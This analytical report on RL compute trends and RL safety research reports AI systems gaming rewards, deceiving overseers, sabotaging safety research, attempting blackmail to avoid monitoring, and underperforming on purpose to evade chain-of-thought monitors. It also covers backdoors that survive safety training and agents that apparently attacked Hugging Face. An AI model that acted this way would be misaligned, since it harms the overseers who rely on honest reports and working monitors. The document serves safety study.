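| Range where OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2's base model was barely better than GPT-4's, though GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years later. GPT-4.5 was the exception, because it was larger. Pretraining started improving again with GPT-5.3, and the loss fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so the first part of this improvement only brought OpenAI's main models up to the level the company had reached in early 2025.

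Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. That fits SemiAnalysis's claim about a shared base model and would mean that RL compute was growing while pretraining was not improving much.

The flat part of the graph may be partly an artefact, however. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI might not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information on average, so a model that predicts the code equally well has a higher loss per token. A loss of 0.91 with the new tokenizer would then be equivalent to about 0.86 with the old one, and a flat line would hide a real improvement. This wouldn't explain the later fall unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

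Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord has a broader concern, that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that the sample of held-out text is small.

Even an accurate graph would be a poor guide to compute, because a company can lower its loss with better algorithms or data as well as with longer runs, and a test on code favours models trained on more code. Pachocki attributes most of the steep improvement in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI systems automating the work. He doesn't say how much of the improvement came from research and how much from compute.

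Pachocki sees pretraining as the main source of a model's intelligence, and RL as one of several ways to bring out abilities that the base model already has. This is close to the third premise of the reassuring argument. But he points out that reasoning in a chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. The graph therefore can't show how much RL contributed, and it doesn't test his view that RL only brings out existing abilities.

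### The convergence forecast in hindsight

In May 2025, Josh You expected RL compute to converge with that of the largest training runs, probably by 2026. Composer 1.5's post-training used more compute than the pretraining of its base model, but that is much easier than matching the largest runs. By the estimate above, Cursor's part of the training for Composer 2.5 used about a fifteenth of the FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for all of Grok 4, which was released ten months earlier. Some of Cursor's part was continued pretraining.

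Cursor's twentyfold increase in a few months is roughly in line with the assumption that RL compute was growing tenfold every three to five months. DeepSeek's growth was far slower. Even at tenfold every five months, its RL compute would have grown about 160-fold between R1 and V3.2, from 5.5% of V3's pretraining compute to nearly 900%. The reported figure for V3.2, "exceeding 10%", could mean a higher share, but presumably not one that high.

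Josh You also argued that growth would slow once RL became a large part of the cost, and Cursor's figures fit this. Between March and May 2026, the compute Cursor used for its own training rose from about 3 times the base model's compute to 5.7 times. That is equivalent to a tenfold increase every seven months, which is slower than before Composer 1.5, though the comparison mixes RL with continued pretraining.

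The evidence supports You's reasoning better than his date. If xAI's slide was accurate, Grok 4 may have reached parity in chip-hours in July 2025, but none of these disclosures shows RL matching the FLOP of one of the largest training runs. Parity has probably also become harder to reach, since OpenAI has started improving its pretraining again. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may still have reached parity in 2026 without announcing it.

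### The supply and price of environments

A developer that wants to do more RL needs new problems to train on or must reuse the ones it has. Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same prompt twice, so running 20 times as many groups of attempts would have required 20 times as many prompts. Reuse worked well in small mathematics experiments by Tan and colleagues, but it may work less well in long runs.

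Developers have found ways to produce training problems without writing each one by hand. DeepSeek used software to generate more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2. Cursor uses earlier versions of Composer to set up environments for training later ones. It also trains Composer on real customer sessions, using customers' reactions as rewards, and can release an improved version several times a day. These sessions are plentiful, but customers' reactions are less reliable rewards than automated test results.

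A rough calculation shows when the price of problems matters more than the price of chips. Take a model with 32 billion active parameters, 16 attempts at each problem and 100,000 tokens per attempt. At 8N FLOP per token, one problem takes:

8 × 32 × 10⁹ × 16 × 100,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

On a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 10% utilisation, this takes a little over an hour and costs about $2.30 at $2 per chip-hour. If the developer paid $200 for each problem (an invented price) and used it once, it would spend nearly 90 times as much on problems as on compute. If the model were ten times as large and the attempts ten times as long, the same problem would need about $230 of compute, roughly as much as the problem itself cost.

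This suggests that a shortage of problems limits RL compute most for small models and short tasks. As models grow and tasks get longer, each problem uses more compute, so RL's share of training can rise without more problems. But longer tasks probably cost more to design and check, and a problem that takes a model a million tokens would be hard to write for $200.

Environments also need their own computers. Cursor ran each environment in a separate virtual machine with a full set of development tools and sometimes a browser, and built clusters that could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines at once. The machines run on CPUs, so the model's FLOP and GPU-hour counts exclude them. RL spending can therefore be higher than a count of AI chips implies.

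### The time long attempts take

Long attempts slow training even for a company with plenty of chips, because an attempt can't be scored until the model finishes it. In the Microsoft run that Lambert cites, the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes. If a run made 5,000 updates and waited 93 minutes for new attempts before each one, the waiting alone would take 323 days, and longer if the run waited for the slowest attempts.

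Developers can make several updates from each batch of attempts. With 16 updates per batch, as in R1-Zero, the same run would take about 20 days. But each update changes the model, so later updates use attempts from an older version, which can destabilise training. DeepSeek dealt with this in V3.2 by ignoring below-average attempts if the current model differed too much from the version that produced them.

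Cursor went further with Composer 2 and let generation and training run without waiting for each other. It sent new parameters to the machines generating text, even in the middle of an attempt, so one version of the model might start a task and a later version finish it. Cursor also saved the state of unfinished attempts so that a hardware failure would not force it to repeat a long one from the start.

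These methods help with attempts of an hour or two, but attempts that last a day would be much harder. Even with 16 updates per batch, 5,000 updates would take about 312 days. The company could use more chips to run more attempts in parallel, which would make each update more reliable, but the attempts wouldn't finish sooner. Long tasks can therefore increase the compute RL uses while slowing the model's learning.

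### Renewed pretraining

Renewed pretraining lowers RL's share of compute unless RL grows in proportion. If a company uses ten times more compute for pretraining, it has to use ten times more for RL to keep the ratio the same. When the company is short of chips, the two stages compete for them.

But better pretraining also makes RL more worthwhile. Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, followed by the same fine-tuning and RL run. The versions with a lower loss earned higher rewards after RL. Shen and colleagues had found the same relationship in chess. A company that improves its base model therefore has a reason to increase RL too, so RL's share could stay the same or rise while pretraining grows.

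### Reused outputs

RL produces successful attempts that a developer can use as training text. For V3.2, DeepSeek generated such text with specialist models trained with RL. A model trained on this text performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further RL closed the gap. This let DeepSeek combine the results of several RL runs in one model without repeating all of them.

Training a model to copy successful attempts takes much less compute than discovering them through RL. Suppose a company collects 50 billion tokens of successful attempts and adds them to the 15 trillion tokens of its next pretraining run. They would make up 0.3% of the text and use about the same share of the compute. The next model would start RL with many of the earlier model's skills, and it might need much less RL to reach the same level. Its measured RL-to-pretraining ratio would then fall, even though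 rewards would have shaped its behaviour just as much.

This makes the ratio much less reliable for judging how much of a model's behaviour comes from human text. In 2022, pretraining text was mostly human writing. Once developers add large amounts of text from models trained with RL, a small RL stage no longer shows that rewards had a small influence. Such text may also affect OpenAI's loss record, because adding successful coding attempts to the pretraining data could make a base model better at predicting code.

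### Safety pauses and limits

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused RL training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause came after OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It also postponed its "largest planned frontier RL run" and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

That phrase compares the run only with OpenAI's other RL runs, so it doesn't give a ratio to pretraining. The largest of those other runs might use a tenth as much compute as pretraining or several times as much. The phrase does suggest that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI was still planning to scale up RL, a year after Grok 4 had led some commentators to doubt the returns from more RL compute.

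A two-week pause is about 4% of a year, so it can't have changed OpenAI's annual RL compute much by itself. If OpenAI used the idle chips for pretraining, the pause would have temporarily lowered RL's share of compute. If the pause only delayed the RL runs, their final size may not have changed.

Pauses for safety reasons are likely to affect RL more than pretraining, because an agent in RL may run programs and use the internet, while a model in pretraining only predicts text. Cursor routes all internet traffic from its training environments through a service that can block requests, to limit their effect on the outside world. If companies need stricter isolation and closer monitoring to train stronger models on realistic tasks, RL will become slower and more expensive.

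Pachocki's proposal could instead increase RL's share of compute. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. If the agreement limited only log-perplexity, developers could stop improving their base models and put the spare compute into RL, which can make a model much more capable without lowering its log-perplexity. To prevent this, the other measurements would have to cover what models can do after RL.

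## 2025 and 2026: whether more reinforcement learning makes models more dangerous

Spending a larger share of compute on RL doesn't by itself make a model more dangerous. In the experiments published so far, the choice of what to reward has mattered more than the amount of training. Some short RL runs have made models deceptive well outside the tasks they trained on, while other RL has made deception rarer.

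A direct test of the risk arguments would vary only the amount of RL. Researchers would train copies of one base model on the same environments for different lengths of time, then measure how often each copy deceived people or sabotaged its work. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a frontier model. The closest substitute is to test checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during a run. Later checkpoints have had more RL, but they are usually also more capable and write longer chains of thought, so it is hard to tell which of these caused any change in behaviour.

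Most research on safety and scale compares models of different sizes, and a larger model hasn't necessarily had more RL. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects reported trends for seven kinds of safety problem and finds that some get worse as models grow while others get better. In one family of vision models, a measure of visual sycophancy rose from 72% at 7 billion parameters to 95% at 72 billion, while reliance on shortcuts in the wording of questions fell from 28% to 5%. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that larger models hack their rewards less, though a 32-billion-parameter model with the better reward design still did so 11.9% of the time.

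### Over-optimising a flawed reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did vary the amount of optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, to see what happens when RL optimises hard for a reward that only approximates what people want. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained a language model to score well on the smaller models. As training went on, the true reward rose and then fell, even as the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

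For RL, this formula fitted the true reward well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true reward since the start of RL, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, so the true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It falls back to its starting level at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times the value of d at the peak.

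Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By this formula, a run whose true reward peaked at step 1,000 would have lost all its gains by about step 2,700. However, the amount of RL at which the peak comes varies. More preference data gave higher true rewards and less over-optimisation. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so greater size did not make over-optimisation worse.

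The formula has held up outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. A more recent successor asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit for a simplified model of the problem:

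Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Δ is the gain in true reward, σ measures how much the true reward varies between answers, K is the KL divergence that training allows, and M is the number of comparisons in the preference data. The fraction p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is about 13.3, so moving the model further than 13.3 nats (19 bits) from its starting point can't raise the limit. More data raises the limit very slowly. A developer would need about 8 trillion comparisons to double the limit set by 1,000.

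The experiments closely matched the predicted pattern. But they involved selecting the best of many answers or reweighting the starting model's outputs, not training a model with RL.

These results support a modest version of the worry. If the reward is flawed and stays fixed, more RL will eventually make the model worse by the standard its developers care about. This over-optimisation needn't make the model dangerous; for example, the model may just pad its answers because the reward model scores longer ones higher. Developers can also improve the reward during training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last.

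Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, because RL needed much more of it than best-of-n selection to achieve the same improvement. A very small, well-targeted change could also alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence, so a low average doesn't show that a model is safe.

### Awareness of being tested

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published one of the few results that follow a worrying behaviour through an RL run. The share of tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over a single run.

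Cotra's argument requires a model that understands how people train and test it. This result suggests that RL can strengthen that understanding, or at least make the model mention it more. The result also makes other safety results harder to trust, because the same study found evidence that awareness of a test causes models to take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. A model that recognises tests more often could therefore look safer without being safer in ordinary use.

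One run can't show whether the rise came from the amount of RL or from something about its environments. The model may also have recognised tests from the beginning and only later started writing this down.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) offers a useful comparison because it tested Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release a checkpoint from every training stage. Each checkpoint answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark three times, and another model judged whether the output showed any awareness of being tested.

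| Olmo 3 checkpoint | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After the final reasoning stage | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Most of the rise in the smaller model came from supervised fine-tuning, before the final reasoning stage. Olmo's developers used RL in that final stage, and the larger model had a further rise there. Heidari and colleagues also found that even the base models internally represented the difference between test prompts and ordinary conversations. This representation became clearer with supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same.

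So awareness of tests doesn't come from RL alone, and a developer that cut back on RL would still have to deal with it. The Olmo rates are far below 20.6%, but the two studies used different models, prompts and judges, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of heavier RL.

### Reward hacking that spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Its researchers chose coding environments from the company's real training that they knew a model could cheat, and gave the model information about the cheats beforehand. Once RL had taught the model to cheat, it also behaved badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims and reasoned about harmful goals. It also sabotaged safety research. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

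Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, which researchers call inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. This probably works because a model that has permission to cheat learns only how to pass the tests, and doesn't learn to be the kind of system that breaks rules.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The system prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. They then measured misalignment with automated conversations and two longer scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor the model. In the other, it could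 frame a colleague for a financial violation to gain more influence.

Misalignment rose as reward hacking became more frequent, and the runs that learned to hack were cheating nearly 100% of the time by the end. Runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. Misalignment was also lower in models trained on a repaired version of the environment, where cheating did not work, and in models given the inoculating prompt.

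This comes close to a controlled test of whether the reward or the amount of RL is responsible. All the models had the same starting point and similar amounts of training, but they behaved differently depending on what the training taught them and how the prompt described it. The run lasted only 24 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Another 24 steps of RL in a sound environment probably wouldn't produce the effect, but a run this short can't show what thousands of steps would do.

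The prompt fix isn't fully reliable. Jose and Stastny report that another team reproduced Anthropic's experiment and found no measurable benefit from the fix on the models they tried. *Shallow Beliefs* also tests an alternative, which is to train the model before RL on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model then approved of reward hacking when asked, but after RL it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's stated views on reward hacking are therefore a poor predictor of how learning to do it will affect the model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common interventions, emergent misalignment can remain but appear only with particular triggers, so a model may pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a trigger is present.

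More RL could raise the risk by giving a model more chances to find an exploit. An exploit that a model finds once in a million attempts would probably not have come up in InstructGPT's short run, but would have had about a 99.5% chance of coming up at least once in R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts. RL could then make the exploit common. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that when a model had picked up some reward hacking before RL, RL made the hacking severe, and it carried over to tasks the model had not trained on. A longer run therefore needs better environments to keep the risk from rising, because the developer has to close loopholes that a shorter run would never have found.

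OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found no broad misalignment from reward hacking on real coding tasks, although deception and sabotage of oversight increased. This effect is narrower than the one Anthropic found, but those two behaviours matter most in the argument about RL.

### How a few bits can change a model broadly

Experiments on emergent misalignment show that narrow training can cause broadly bad behaviour. RL may therefore change a model's character a lot even though, by Ord's calculation, outcome rewards carry few bits.

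Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

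That was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from every token, so the example answers may have carried enough information to describe a malicious character in detail. Wang and colleagues instead trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with RL. A grader rewarded wrong answers, so the model received only a score and no text to copy. It still became broadly misaligned, and increasingly so as training went on.

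The researchers argue that misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it. They found a feature in GPT-4o, meaning a recurring pattern of activity, that they associated with a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. If a model has already learned about many villains from text, training only has to favour one of them, and the reward doesn't have to describe it.

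The run in *Shallow Beliefs* suggests how little information this can take. It had 24 steps with four problems per step. If the model made, say, 16 attempts at each problem, it would have received 1,536 rewards. If each reward was a pass or fail, together they could carry at most 1,536 bits, or 192 bytes. The hints in the prompt supplied the cheats, so the rewards only had to make the model use them.

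This weakens the reassuring argument. Its third premise, that RL mostly makes existing patterns more or less common, may well be true. But the fourth premise, that such an adjustment is unlikely to produce dangerous goals, doesn't follow from the third, because the patterns in human text include deceit and malice, and a small adjustment can bring them out.

A small amount of training can also reverse misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 200 harmless examples and completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, as measured on their test questions. Their RL experiments rewarded bad answers, which no developer would do on purpose, and the later checkpoints became incoherent as well as misaligned. The experiments are evidence that a small RL stage can do great damage, but not that ordinary RL usually does.

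### Reinforcement learning that reduces deception

In their study, Apollo Research and OpenAI also used RL to make models safer. They trained o3 to reason about written principles against covert action before it acted. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Additional RL thus reduced the behaviour that, according to the worried argument, it should encourage, because the training rewarded something different.

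Some of that fall may be due to models getting better at recognizing tests, since the study found that this awareness makes covert actions rarer. The result is still evidence against a simple rule that more RL means more deception.

OpenAI reports something similar on a larger scale for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and attributes this partly to how the company graded the model during RL. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI also credits changes to the pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that awareness of tests limits what the alignment evaluations can establish.

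Safety training can act only on behaviour that appears during training. Canale gave Qwen models a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Safety training removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples when the trainer knew the trigger, but failed to remove it at four of the five model sizes when the trainer didn't. That training was supervised fine-tuning, but RL has the same limitation.

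### Reading the chain of thought

RL also affects how easily people can detect bad behaviour. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki recalls results from 2023 that convinced him OpenAI could scale the training of reasoning models, which allowed pretrained models to form their own chains of thought. This training gave developers a great deal of reasoning to read, and a monitor, usually another language model, can search it for signs of cheating before the reasoning model acts.

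Korbak's talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* gives two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought works. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and they struggle to leave things out even when told to. Korbak also lists ways monitoring could stop working. Training might make the text drift away from readable English, put direct pressure on the chain of thought to look good, or change it indirectly through rewards on the output. Developers might also adopt designs that reason internally, without text. Longer RL runs give the three training effects more time to develop, but the size of those effects depends on the rewards.

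Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested the indirect route. They gave three open models three kinds of task: following a clear instruction, such as staying under a word limit; judging two answers fairly; and writing code that passed every test. One copy of each model earned rewards for doing the task correctly. Another earned faulty rewards, which favoured violating the instruction, preferring answers from one company's model, or writing code that failed some of the tests. Neither copy received any reward for what it wrote in its chain of thought.

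The models with faulty rewards learned to break the instruction in at least 59% of coding attempts and at least 93% of attempts at the other tasks. Their reasoning usually gave no sign of it. A model might discuss how to stay within the word limit and then write three times that many words. On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the attempts that broke the instruction.

This makes sense, because an outcome reward also reinforces reasoning that had nothing to do with the success. If the output scores well, training doesn't penalize the model for leaving out the real reason for it. Simple behaviours like these also don't require a chain of thought. Complicated sabotage would probably require more written reasoning, so the 18% shouldn't be read as its detection rate.

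Training can also improve monitorability, so the effect depends on the objective, as it does with deception. Yan and Hewitt had a language model guess which behaviour the reward favoured, using only past attempts and their scores, and added that guess to the prompts during RL. The models then discussed the faulty reward openly, and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that post-training can restore the connection between a model's reasoning and its behaviour, and even make it stronger than it was originally.

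The problem has appeared in a frontier model, Astra. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI saw no evidence that it was hiding coded messages in ordinary text, and suggested that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

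No published result attributes this decline to the amount of RL. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL Astra had or how that compares with GPT-5.6 Sol. One possible cause is Astra's looped Transformer, which passes text through some of the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more reasoning before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), this design alarmed several safety experts mainly because other companies might copy it and take it further, not necessarily because it had made Astra harder to monitor.

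Astra also shows why a single measure of danger is inadequate. OpenAI reports that Astra misbehaves less than its predecessor, but that any misbehavior would be harder for people to catch. This makes the reported decrease in misbehavior harder to verify.

### If inference provides the gains

Ord's estimates imply that companies will increasingly improve their models by letting them reason for longer, which changes who pays for progress and when. On his figures, using ten times as much RL compute improves a model about as much as letting it use three times as many tokens per answer. If a company spends $50 million on RL and $1 billion a year on serving its model, the extra RL would cost $450 million once, while the extra tokens would cost $2 billion every year, so RL would clearly be the better purchase.

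If RL already costs $500 million, increasing it tenfold would cost another $4.5 billion. That is more than the company would spend on longer answers in two years, and it may replace the model before then, so it would do better to spend the money on inference. Each improvement would then make the model more expensive to use, and the same chips could run only a third as many copies.

Some forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume that a company can run huge numbers of copies of its best model to do research. If the best performance requires very long chains of thought, the company can run fewer copies at first, and progress may be slower than those forecasts suggest. On Epoch AI's estimates, falling inference prices would ease this constraint within a year or two. OpenAI's renewed progress in pretraining also makes it less likely that most of the gains will have to come from inference.

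Heavier use of inference would also complicate safety testing. A developer that tests a model with a small token budget may miss abilities that appear when the model uses ten times as many tokens, as it might for a wealthy customer or after the service becomes cheaper.

### What compute-based rules miss

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The rough estimates for Composer 2.5 are about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining its base model and about 3.4 × 10²⁵ for Cursor's further training. The total is about four times the threshold, but a rule that counted only pretraining would put the model below it. The EU's guidelines count more than pretraining, including even the compute used to generate synthetic data. But a regulator can apply such a rule only if the developer has kept records of its RL, including the attempts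 it discarded.

As a measure of progress, OpenAI's pretraining loss also leaves out what RL adds.

Counting RL compute properly would help regulators judge how capable a model might be, but not what it has learned to do. If the 16 attempts per problem in the *Shallow Beliefs* example averaged 5,000 tokens, the run that made a 70-billion-parameter model misaligned took about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU's threshold. To notice such a run, a regulator would need to know which behaviours the environments rewarded and how often the model cheated in them.
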